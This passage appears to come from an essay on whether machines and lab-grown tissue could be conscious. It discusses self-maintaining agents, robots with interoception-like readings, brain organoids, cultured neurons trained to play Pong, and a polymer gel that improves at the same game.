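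The difference would be smaller for an agent that had to earn money to pay for its own computing, because its actions would affect whether it kept running. But its owner could stop it, keep a copy for a year and start it again with nothing lost, whereas an organism that stops maintaining itself soon falls apart. On Causal Liability Theory, the restarted copy might not be the same subject. A critic can ask why being easy to preserve should count against having experiences, since people would not become less conscious if doctors learned to freeze and revive them.

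A robot's physical condition can affect what it does next. A delivery robot might monitor its battery, motor temperature and risk of falling, and its needs can conflict. For example, stopping to cool down may leave it without enough power to get home. Solms thinks feelings serve partly to rank such needs. Robots may also be able to meet Merker's requirement of a stable model of the body in its surroundings, as the robot vacuum cleaner suggests.

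Theorists who require self-production would still exclude the robot, because a factory made its parts and a technician replaces them. Whether UBCAT excludes it depends on whether battery and temperature readings count as interoception. If only a system that must keep itself alive can have interoception, the readings don't count, and UBCAT excludes robots because they aren't alive rather than because of anything about their loops.

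Vieira and Gabora (2026), in *Autocatalytic Constraint Closure as an Organizational Principle for Machine Consciousness*, propose another kind of closure that a machine might achieve without a living body. They look for networks of ideas that help produce one another, making the whole network more coherent and self-sustaining. They find limited versions in current AI systems within a single task, but none that persists across contexts. Long-term memory could change that and would also give the system a history, though maintaining a coherent view of the world would still differ from keeping itself in existence.

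### Brain organoids

Brain organoids are made of human neurons but can't report anything, the opposite of a language model. Scientists can make stem cells from adult cells and guide them to become brain tissue, which then organises itself. *Facing the possibility of consciousness in human brain organoids* (Wood, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes organoids with tens of millions of neurons, a tiny fraction of the number in an adult brain. The largest are about the size of a little fingertip. Most lack blood vessels, which limits their growth.

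Sceptics of consciousness in organoids point to their missing structures and lack of a body or senses. The International Society for Stem Cell Research has exempted organoids from some kinds of ethical oversight, saying there is no biological evidence that they are conscious or feel pain. Wood and colleagues reply that organoids produce coordinated rhythms resembling the EEG of premature infants. They add that integrated information theory doesn't require contact with the outside world for consciousness, and that better scaffolds and blood supply will soon weaken the argument that organoids are too small.

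One argument that brain organoids could become conscious is that they develop by themselves along the same path as a brain. Heart organoids begin to beat when they are mature enough, so on this view sceptics should explain why brain organoids would develop other brain functions but not consciousness. This is a good reply to the claim that consciousness could never emerge in organoids. It doesn't make consciousness likely, because an organoid may stop developing well short of a working brain, as current ones do. A beating heart is also easy to see, while nobody knows what observation would show that an organoid had begun to have experiences.

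A version of PCI can be calculated for tissue outside a brain. In 2018, Mattia D'Andola and colleagues stimulated slices of ferret cortex in a dish and measured the complexity of the response. It was low when the slices produced slow waves like those of deep sleep, and it rose when drugs made their activity more like that of waking cortex. But these results give no reason to think that the cutoff used for people, or any other cutoff, separates conscious tissue from unconscious tissue.

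### Neurons that learned to play Pong

Brett Kagan and colleagues gave cultured neurons the outside loop that organoids usually lack. In *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience when embodied in a simulated game-world* (2022), they grew about 800,000 human or mouse cells in a flat layer on a grid of electrodes. The electrodes connected the culture to a simple version of the video game Pong:

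1. Electrical pulses told the culture where the ball was, by their location and frequency.
2. The computer moved the paddle according to which of several other regions was more active.
3. If the paddle hit the ball, the culture received a brief, regular burst of stimulation.
4. If it missed, the culture received irregular stimulation for four seconds.

The researchers expected neurons to change their activity in ways that made their input more predictable. Over 20-minute sessions, the cultures' rallies became longer. Cultures that received no feedback didn't improve in the same way, so the improvement seems to have depended on the consequences of the cultures' own activity.

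The word "sentience" in the title caused more dispute than the result. Kagan and colleagues defined it as responding to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes, which does not require feeling. By that definition, a thermostat that learns a household's habits would also be sentient. In 2023, Fuat Balci and 29 other researchers objected that the experiment didn't support claims of either sentience or intelligence, and that most readers would take the words in their ordinary sense. Kagan's team answered that the field needed agreed terms. It does, but using a word in an unusual sense in a title is a poor way to establish them.

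The culture has more of the features causal theorists look for than a language model does. Its neurons physically act on one another, its output changes its later input, and its cells maintain themselves as long as someone feeds them. Yet missing the ball doesn't threaten the cells. Irregular stimulation may change their activity without being unpleasant, and calling it a punishment would assume the experience the experiment was supposed to reveal.

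Later work has mostly studied how well such cultures learn. Moein Khajehnejad, Kagan and others compared them with standard learning algorithms and found that the cultures improved more when both had the same small amount of practice. In 2025, Kagan's company, Cortical Labs, began selling a computer that contains living human neurons, so such experiments are no longer limited to a few specialised laboratories.

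Learning the game may not require neurons. In 2024, Vincent Strong, Yoshikatsu Hayashi and colleagues connected a polymer gel to a similar version of Pong. Electrical stimulation moves charged particles through the gel, and they drift back slowly, so the gel's state depends partly on earlier stimulation. The gel's play also improved with practice. Anyone who counts the neurons' improvement as a sign of experience must therefore either count the gel's as well or point to something else about the neurons, such as how they are wired or that they are alive.
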